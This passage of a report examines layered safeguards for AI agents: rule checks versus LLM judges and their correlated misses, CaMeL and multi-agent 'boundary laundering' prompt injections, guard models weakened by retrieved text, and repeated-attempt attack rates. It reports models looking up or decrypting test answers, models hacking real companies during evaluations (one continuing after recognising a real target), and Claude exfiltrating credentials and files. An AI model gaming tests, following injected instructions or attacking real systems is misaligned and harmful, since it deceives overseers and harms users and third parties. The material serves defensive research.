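where ln is the natural logarithm. Real checks have different miss rates, so g is their geometric mean, which for two checks is the square root of the product. For the two pairs above, this gives

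- Haiku and Opus: ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.3
- Rules and Opus: ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.1

The second judge is therefore worth about a third of an independent layer, and the rules are worth a full one. Adding Sonnet as a third judge only reduces the joint misses of Haiku and Opus from 29 to 26, and the three judges together are worth 1.5 independent layers.

The measure can overstate the number of layers when a pair has unequal miss rates. Suppose one check misses 10% of cases and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses. The second check adds nothing, but the formula gives ln(0.1) / ln(0.224), or 1.5 layers. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value for each pair next to the measured one. The lowest possible values for the two pairs above are 1.00 and 1.06, so unequal miss rates don't explain the contrast between them.

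### Why rules and judges miss different actions

A second *AgentTrust* report, published in June (Yang, 2026), divides dangerous actions into two types. Some contain recognisable text, such as a private key written into a program, which a rule can find reliably and with little computation. Others look just like harmless actions. For example, an agent may use the same upload command to send routine usage data or stolen customer records. A pattern that matches one also matches the other, but a judge can consider what the action is for.

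Yang concludes that no number of extra rules can cover the second type. This is true if the two actions have the same text, but in many of the examples their destinations differ, and a rule could check the destination against an approved list. Even then, an attacker might misuse an approved destination.

It is less clear why different judges miss the same actions. Actions with disguised commands got past two judges at once less often than other actions did, although disguise seemed a plausible shared cause because an encoded command might confuse every language model. Such cases are few, so the result mainly shows that disguise is not the obvious explanation.

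Combining rules with a judge can also increase false alarms. In the May report, adding a DeepSeek judge to the rules cut the miss rate on one set of tests from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. The judge alone had a false alarm rate of 7.5%, so the combined rate is close to the 9.6% expected if the rules and the judge raised false alarms independently. The share of correct verdicts fell from 95% to 88%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have removed the judge, even though it stopped most of the attacks the rules had missed.

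### Independence without competence

The rules did well on the kinds of action their developers had in mind and badly on a new domain.

| Collection | Dangerous actions | Missed by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Internal, used to develop the rules | 129 | 6.2% |
| Independent, written after a version of the rules was frozen | 344 | 6.1% |
| External, mostly cloud services, databases and software supply chains | 87 | 52.9% |

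The table compares two options for a developer who can add one check to a hypothetical judge that misses 10% of dangerous actions. One is the rules, assuming their misses are independent of the judge's. The other is a second judge whose misses correlate with the first one's as strongly as Haiku's do with Opus's.

| Added check | Its own miss rate | Phi | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, familiar actions | 6% | 0 | 0.6% |
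| Rules, new domain | 53% | 0 | 5.3% |
| Second judge | 10% | 0.43 | 4.9% |

On familiar actions, adding the rules helps about eight times as much as adding a second judge. On the new domain, the second judge helps slightly more, despite the correlation. Yang's paired comparisons changed in a similar way. On the independent collection, if only a block counts as a stop, rules and a judge did significantly better than two judges in all 12 comparisons. On the external collection, they did better in only 1 of 12. Yang withdrew the general claim that rules and a judge beat two judges.

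### A better set of rules that added nothing

A developer might respond by writing rules for the new domain. Yang tested a pack of additional cloud rules, written without using the external collection. When only a block counts as a stop, the pack reduced the rules' misses on all 560 actions from 78 to 62, or by about a fifth.

To measure how much this helped a stack, Yang counted, for each of the four possible sets of three judges, the dangerous actions that all three missed and the rules stopped. The total was 86 both with and without the pack. The pack stopped 15 more actions in the external collection, but all four judges had already stopped every one. It also stopped two more in the independent collection, neither of which had got past any set of three judges.

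By comparison, a fourth judge added 22. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, still added 9. How much a check misses on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to the stack. A developer who measured only the rules would have reported an improvement that did not make the stack any safer.

The pack also made the rules look less independent of Sonnet. If a review also counts as a stop, the rules missed 46 actions in the external collection before the pack and 29 after it. Sonnet missed 3 of these in both cases. The pair let through exactly the same actions, but it fell from 1.7 equivalent layers to 1.5 because the shared misses made up a larger share of the rules' misses. Correlation can therefore change entirely because of cases that never reach the user.

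These results concern one pack and fewer than twenty newly stopped actions. Yang warns against concluding that new rules are always redundant, and a pack aimed at actions the judges miss might do much better.

### No correlation detected, but independence not established

A test may find no correlation because it has too little data. The rules and Opus shared only 7 misses, and a few more or fewer would change the estimated correlation considerably. To claim independence, Yang needed evidence that any correlation was small.

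Yang used the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a judge misses an action that the rules missed with the odds that it misses one they stopped. Independence gives an odds ratio of 1. For the rules and Opus it is

(7/68) / (52/433) = 0.86.

Before the final data came in, Yang decided to accept a pair as practically independent only if its 90% interval lay between 0.5 and 2. This pair failed because its interval runs from 0.37 to 1.79. At the miss rates Yang measured, that interval corresponds to joint miss rates of about 0.6% to 2.1%, so the data are consistent with the 1.4% that independence predicts but also with a rate one and a half times as high. The other three pairs failed too. The interval for the rules and GPT-5.5 runs from 0.31 to 10 because they had only two misses in common.

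A second test required phi to be below 0.3, and all four pairs passed. Yang had planned to run the pairs of judges through the same test as a control. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed, although their misses are clearly correlated, with an odds ratio of 8.5. Sonnet missed 5 of the 8 actions that GPT-5.5 missed, but phi for the pair is only 0.15 because their miss rates are so different. Yang sensibly discarded the test after this result.

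A developer can use these results to choose which checks to combine, but the results are not good enough to justify multiplying the checks' miss rates in a safety claim.

### When a check hands the case to a human

All the miss rates in the central comparison count "review" as a catch because the action doesn't run immediately, though a reviewer may later allow it. GPT-5.5 returned "review" on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than the rules or the other judges.

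If every review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed only 8 actions (1.4%) and was by far the most accurate judge. If only blocks count, it failed to stop 55 (9.8%), close to Opus at 10.9%. Five conclusions, including this one, changed with the counting rule, and each time the judge that deferred more looked better when reviews counted as catches.

Neither rule is right for every deployment. If a reviewer stops a share h of the dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 hands over, its miss rate is

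(8 + 47 × (1 − h)) / 560.

A reviewer who stops 80% of them brings the rate to 3.1%. If no reviewer is available, the software needs a default. If it runs the action after a delay, h is 0. If it never runs the action, review has the same effect as a block, and harmless actions that the judge sends for review become false alarms. Yang couldn't estimate h because the study had no human reviewers.

Naming a human as the fallback doesn't make that person an effective check, as with the driver who is supposed to notice a wrong speed limit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users of an agent have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe, and argues that a human helps only if they "can independently see into the loop". A reviewer who sees only the agent's explanation of an action is likely to repeat the agent's mistake.

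The number of reviews also matters. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and warns that one person can't review the actions of many agents. Its evidence comes from 125 actions and simulated reviewers, so the size of the effect in real people is unknown. AgentTrust also returns "review" whenever its judge is unreachable. This is safer than letting the action run, but a judge outage could send a reviewer far more cases than usual.

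### Judges from different companies

Developers often try to make judges more independent by choosing models from different companies. In Yang's study, this helped very little. Pairing a DeepSeek judge with any of the other four was equivalent to having 1.3 to 1.4 layers, about the same as pairing two Claude judges. GPT-5.5 seemed somewhat more independent of the Claude models, but about half of that advantage disappeared when reviews no longer counted as catches.

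Larger studies had found similar mistakes in models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models' answers on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and 71 models' answers on another 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| Question set | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
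|---|---|---|
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |

This differs from phi, which measures whether two models fail on the same question but not whether they give the same wrong answer. When they do give the same wrong answer, comparing them doesn't reveal the error, just as comparing a car's camera with its map doesn't reveal a false speed limit that was copied from the camera into the map.

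Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points in the smaller group and 7 in the larger. More accurate models also did so more often, even if they came from different companies. Replacing two weak judges with two strong ones may therefore reduce mistakes while making the remaining ones more alike.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. In its basic form it is

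similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If two models with the same accuracy are instead both right or both wrong on 90% of questions, their similarity is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

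Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar among the more capable models. Question difficulty did not seem to explain much of the trend, but the study couldn't establish the cause, and it used only multiple-choice questions.

In the same study, 9 language-model judges marked the answers of 39 models. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after correction for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. This supports the concern that a judge similar to the agent it checks will share the agent's mistakes.

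These two studies used older models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by having each choose the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models. The three judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with each other (0.40).

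The correlation between a leading model's errors and a small model's was only 0.07. Adding the small models to a panel of leading ones therefore made the panel's errors more independent, but it didn't always make the panel more accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. As with the rules, a weaker check that makes different errors helps only if it is right often enough.

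Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that even nine judges from seven model families contained little independent information. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average phi was 0.39, and a standard formula for correlated votes gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 effective votes.

Kohli's number can't be compared directly with Yang's, because Kohli's measures how much averaging reduces random error in the panel's vote, while Yang's measures how often every check misses. But all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent.

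How much this matters depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A rule that blocks an action when any one judge objects could make use of that one model, though such rules usually raise more false alarms.

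Some evidence supports choosing judges from different companies. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compared all ten panels of three from five judges, using 243 samples of agent behaviour. The two most accurate panels each combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and panels with two models from one company ranked lower. Some of these panels also included older or weaker models, so the ranking doesn't show how much the mix of companies contributed. Choosing different companies is easy and may help a little, but Yang's results suggest that adding a different kind of check helps far more, provided it works well.

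### Who wrote the rules and the tests

Yang's own project produced AgentTrust, its rules and all three collections of actions. Yang alone labelled the 300 internal actions, and the developers used them to tune the rules. The project's team froze one version of the rules before writing the 630 actions of the independent collection, but then added rules when an action exposed a gap. The miss rate on these two collections is therefore low partly because the rules were fitted to them. This fitting probably had little effect on the measured independence, because the rules before these additions gave nearly the same number of equivalent layers on the independent collection.

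The 189 external actions are a better test of competence. A language model helped construct them, and a person outside the project labeled them without seeing the original labels. Yang kept only the actions on which the two labels agreed. That removes many ambiguous actions, which real agents will often propose.

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those only a field in the technical record revealed the change. Versions can differ greatly. Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms on 379 harmless ones, while Sonnet 4.6, in a separate run under somewhat different conditions, missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. The contrast between rule pairs and judge pairs held despite these changes, but a developer who tested a stack with one version couldn't rely on it having the same miss rate with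 another.

Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on dangerous code from another team. On the 558 examples that all of them judged, the rules failed to stop 431 and each judge failed to stop between 336 and 407. The rules were still less correlated with the judges than the judges were with each other, but each pairing of the rules with a judge was only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. Much of the correlation between the rules and the judges came from examples that were hard for both, even though they work very differently.

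## Checks that consult something outside the language model

Pattern rules and language-model judges work differently, but both judge a proposed action by its text, which an attacker may have influenced. A road map helps when someone has altered a sign with tape, because the tape doesn't change the map. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to the map is the user's own request, as long as the software works out what the request calls for before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

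*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that follows this idea. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material an agent will read, such as a web page or a document. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email telling an assistant to forward all its owner's messages to a third party. Willison had seen "alarmingly little progress" on the problem in two and a half years and welcomed CaMeL as an exception.

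### One email task, step by step

CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code one line at a time. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design in detail. Suppose a user asks the agent to find the notes from Monday's meeting and email a summary to Bob. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

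1. The planner, a language model, receives the request and a description of the available tools. It receives no emails or documents.
2. The planner writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, gets a summary of them and emails the summary to Bob.
3. The interpreter fetches the notes and stores them under a name that the program can refer to. The planner never reads the contents. The interpreter also records where the notes came from.
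4. A second model, the reader, summarises the notes. It has no tools, so it can only return text. The interpreter labels the summary as derived from the notes.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, for example that only people who can open the notes may receive text derived from them. If Bob can't open them, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user to confirm, according to the technology news site TechSpot.

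If the notes contain a hidden instruction to send them to an outside address, the reader may follow it but can only return a bad summary, because the program has only one email step and takes the recipient from the user's request. In an ordinary agent, the same model reads the notes and chooses the next action, so the hidden text could lead it to send a second email.

The policy check matters more if the user asks the agent to email "whoever chaired the meeting". The agent then takes the recipient's address from the notes, so an attacker who can edit the notes can substitute another address without changing the program. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this, and only a policy on who may receive the notes would stop the email.

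### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*AgentDojo* is a benchmark of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in which some tool results contain hidden instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports results from running CaMeL's released code on this benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system. The comparison may understate what CaMeL can do, because it comes from a competitor that had to adapt CaMeL's code to a different interface.

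Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the benchmark to teams in which one agent passes parts of a task to others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, with and without CaMeL on every agent.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
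| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL's drawback shows most clearly on a different benchmark of 112 professional tasks, where it lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

In these results, GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks with CaMeL and gained no security, because every attack failed even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark more than the model, and cite red teaming that succeeded against every leading model it covered. Their caution is reasonable, because old attacks on sign readers also looked harmless in simulation until researchers redesigned them. Still, a developer has to weigh a measured loss of completed tasks against protection from attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

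Part of the loss arises because the planner has to write code that processes a tool's output before any output exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add the exact output format to every tool's description. Some requests don't fit the design at all. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a manager's latest email requires, the planner can't know the steps in advance because they depend on what the email says. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) calls building this separation permanently into an agent "a rigid design choice".

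### What a fixed plan leaves open

A plan can contain alternatives, such as paying an invoice if it matches an order and asking the user if it doesn't. Someone who forges a matching invoice can't add a new action to the plan but can steer it towards payment. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee. An attacker can also make the summary in the email example false, and Bob may then act on it.

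CaMeL also trusts the user's request, which an attacker may have written. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address. A planner given the same prompt could have included the transfer in its plan. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the files and network addresses the agent can reach would have helped, because they apply regardless of who asked.

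Another gap appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. CaMeL protected each agent, but the database the team used contained a hidden instruction. The first two agents treated the database text as data and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a request from its user. The third agent messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

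Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering. It accounts for every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents in their benchmark, about nine out of 4,745. They also prove that the guarantee can fail in any such team that has a source of untrusted text and lets users request any tool's result and have it passed to another tool or agent. Similarly, when cars copy a false speed limit from a taped sign into a map, the record of where it came from can be lost.

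The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data in each message that agents exchange. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keep their labels. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, and its task completion rate was only 3.2 percentage points lower than when CaMeL was applied to each agent separately.

### Documents that a guard model reads as more text

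A document from outside the conversation is not necessarily an external check. Many chat systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for relevant documents and adds them to the user's question. If a guard model receives the combined text, it processes the documents in the same way as the question. This is like printing a car's map beside the road sign and using the same camera to read both.

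*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how retrieved passages affect a guard model's verdicts. The researchers added the five best-matching Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions. Five guard models (three versions of Llama Guard and two GPT-oss models) classified every question with and without the passages. They also judged about 54,000 answers from eight chat models, again with and without the passages. Harmless background doesn't change whether a question or answer is harmful, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

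The researchers define the flip rate as the share of verdicts that changed. They also tested the guards on 1,569 harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake.

| What the guard judged | Flip rate | Share of flips that made a correct verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 10.9% | 72% |
| Answers to harmful questions | 8.4% | 64% |
| Harmless questions | About 14% | 33% |

The 64% figure comes from only 150 flips that the researchers labelled by hand. On harmful questions, the flip rate ranged from 3% to 24% across guards, and the passages raised the average miss rate by about 7 percentage points.

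On harmless questions, most flips corrected a false alarm. The passages therefore seem to push the guards towards "safe" whether or not the question is harmful, much as a more lenient threshold would. That reduces false alarms and increases misses, but it doesn't help a guard distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones. Other results support this reading. One passage was enough to cause most of the effect, and randomly picked passages also changed verdicts, although they contained no relevant evidence.

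Two simple remedies did little. Longer reasoning lowered the larger GPT-oss model's flip rate by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guards it increased the share of flips on questions that changed a correct judgment to an incorrect one.

The passages were background for the chat model, so the study doesn't rule out that a guard could benefit from a document meant to help it, such as a policy. It covers only five guards and one collection of documents. Still, it gives developers a good reason to have the guard judge the question without the retrieved text. A separate check then has to look for instructions hidden in the documents, since the guard no longer reads them. Anthropic does something similar in its agent products, where software can inspect tool results before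 they reach the model.

### Test runs and proof checkers

Developers can check a program that a language model has written by running it. The outcome doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks, which makes a test run more independent of the model than a judge that reads the code. But a test run covers only the cases in it. If a program fails on a share q of inputs, it passes n randomly chosen tests with probability

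(1 − q)^n.

A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 13% chance of passing 200 tests. If all the tests are easy, the chance is higher.

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. It can confirm that another program meets its specification on all inputs, but someone first has to write that specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, but the checker cannot detect the omission.

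The result is like a GPS error that places a car on the street beside a motorway. The car then gets correct map data for the wrong road, so a more accurate map wouldn't help.

A language model that writes both a program and its tests can put the same misunderstanding into each. The tests then pass despite the error, so passing them is weak evidence that the program is correct. Boeing was similarly concerned that separately written programs would all inherit an error in the requirements. Tests written by someone who has read the original request are a better check, provided the model can't access the answers. If it passes by looking them up, the result is no evidence that the program works. Anthropic reports that Claude models have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and have recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key.

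Anthropic also describes an external check that worked as designed but didn't stop an attack. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could send data only to approved internet addresses, including that of Anthropic's own service. An attacker's file led Claude to upload a user's documents to the attacker's account on that service. The software allowed the upload because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by also checking whose account a request uses.

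### A hundred attempts against an agent

An attacker can usually try more than once. On a benchmark of prompt injections, Anthropic reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% with a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Quoting only the first number would make the agent look about fifty times safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, of the time. The measured rate is lower, even though the attacker adapts. Rounding could explain the difference, because a true rate of 0.055% per attempt rounds to 0.1% but would give about 5% after 100 attempts. The difference could also arise because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. For example, if 94% of tasks resisted every attempt and each attempt on the other 6% had a 2%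 chance of success, the average success rate would be 0.12% for one attempt and 5.2% after 100.

The two explanations imply different success rates for an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts. If every task has the same 0.055% chance per attempt, the success rate reaches 42%. If only 6% of tasks are vulnerable, the rate stops at 6%, and the developer can focus on finding what those tasks have in common. Results for each task would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

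Additional safeguards around the model can reduce these rates, but some barely do. Anthropic also tested agents that use a web browser, giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Without additional safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. An older set of safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

When a safeguard instead limits what an agent can reach, repeating an attack usually gives the same result. If the user's passwords are never on the machine where the agent runs, every attempt to steal them from that machine fails. But if the limit has a gap, as with the upload to an approved address, an attack that uses it is likely to work repeatedly. Anthropic therefore recommends setting such limits first, then using classifiers and training to influence what the agent does within them. It found that widely used isolation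 software held up well and that the failures were in components it had built itself.

These limits can also interfere with other checks. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the user's computer. This isolation prevents a company's security software from monitoring what Claude does there, so administrators have to read the logs afterwards.

Asking the user before each risky action is a weaker substitute. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of such requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, but Anthropic also observed that people paid less attention as the requests accumulated. It now offers a classifier that can approve actions in the user's place. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what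 the user wanted. Anthropic doesn't present it as a replacement for isolation.

### An open network at one testing contractor

Developers test new models' hacking ability by having them attack simulated companies. During such tests at the contractor Irregular, models from several developers broke into the systems of real companies.

Anthropic made the first disclosure on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. The models were told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration by Irregular had left it on, and neither company knew. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that its model had breached another company and also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular called it "the exact same evaluation-environment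 issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* carries matching statements from Meta and Irregular.

Google followed on 18 September, confirming that Gemini had accessed three companies' systems in May after misidentifying them as authorised targets, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In its published remarks, Google mentions changes to the contractor's testing procedures but doesn't describe a configuration fault. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* attributes that explanation to Irregular, which said that internet access was unintentionally available. The security news site The Record adds that OpenAI acknowledged a similar incident at Irregular.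 That incident is separate from the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

The table sets out what the statements and reports support for each developer.

| Developer | Unintended internet access | Fictional target shared a real company's or website's name |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Confirmed by Anthropic and Irregular | In one of three incidents |
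| Meta | Confirmed by Meta and Irregular | Not stated by Meta |
| OpenAI | Acknowledged by OpenAI | Yes, according to The Record |
| Google | Stated by Irregular, not in Google's quoted remarks | In one case, according to Eastern Eye |

Anthropic and Meta clearly shared one fault, the open internet connection. Google's case probably had the same cause, but the evidence is weaker. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the disclosures after Anthropic's concern the same underlying issue, but it appeared in August, before Google's confirmation, and doesn't name Google.

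Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, in which the name of an invented company matched a real domain. This conflicts with Anthropic's account, which describes three incidents in three scenarios, only one of which involved a matching name. Irregular also argues that the cases are not materially separate incidents. A critic, Woodward, objected in The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right. If one overheated room destroys several disks, reliability engineers usually count several failures with a common cause.

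The other safeguards in Anthropic's tests gave little protection once the network was open. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses for released models, to measure what the models could do. The models still had their own judgement, but the prompt had given them false information. Mythos 5 at first recognised that its actions would be a real attack if the internet was real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, and Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions about its models from so few incidents.

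The prompt and the network settings were not independent safeguards, because both relied on the same untested belief that the environment was closed. Trying to reach an outside address from the test machines would have been an external check on that belief. Anthropic writes that carefully validating the internet connections beforehand, or monitoring during the tests, would have helped reveal the fault sooner.

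Monitoring would have been difficult. Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that existing classifiers flag most of the hacking the models are supposed to do. A monitor that wrongly flagged only 1% of simulations would raise about 100 false alarms for every real breach.

Irregular now plans to check before each run that its fictional names don't match real ones. This could prevent a fictional domain from matching a real one again, but it would not have prevented another of Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The package's name came from a fictional company's documents, and a search before the test would have found no package with that name.
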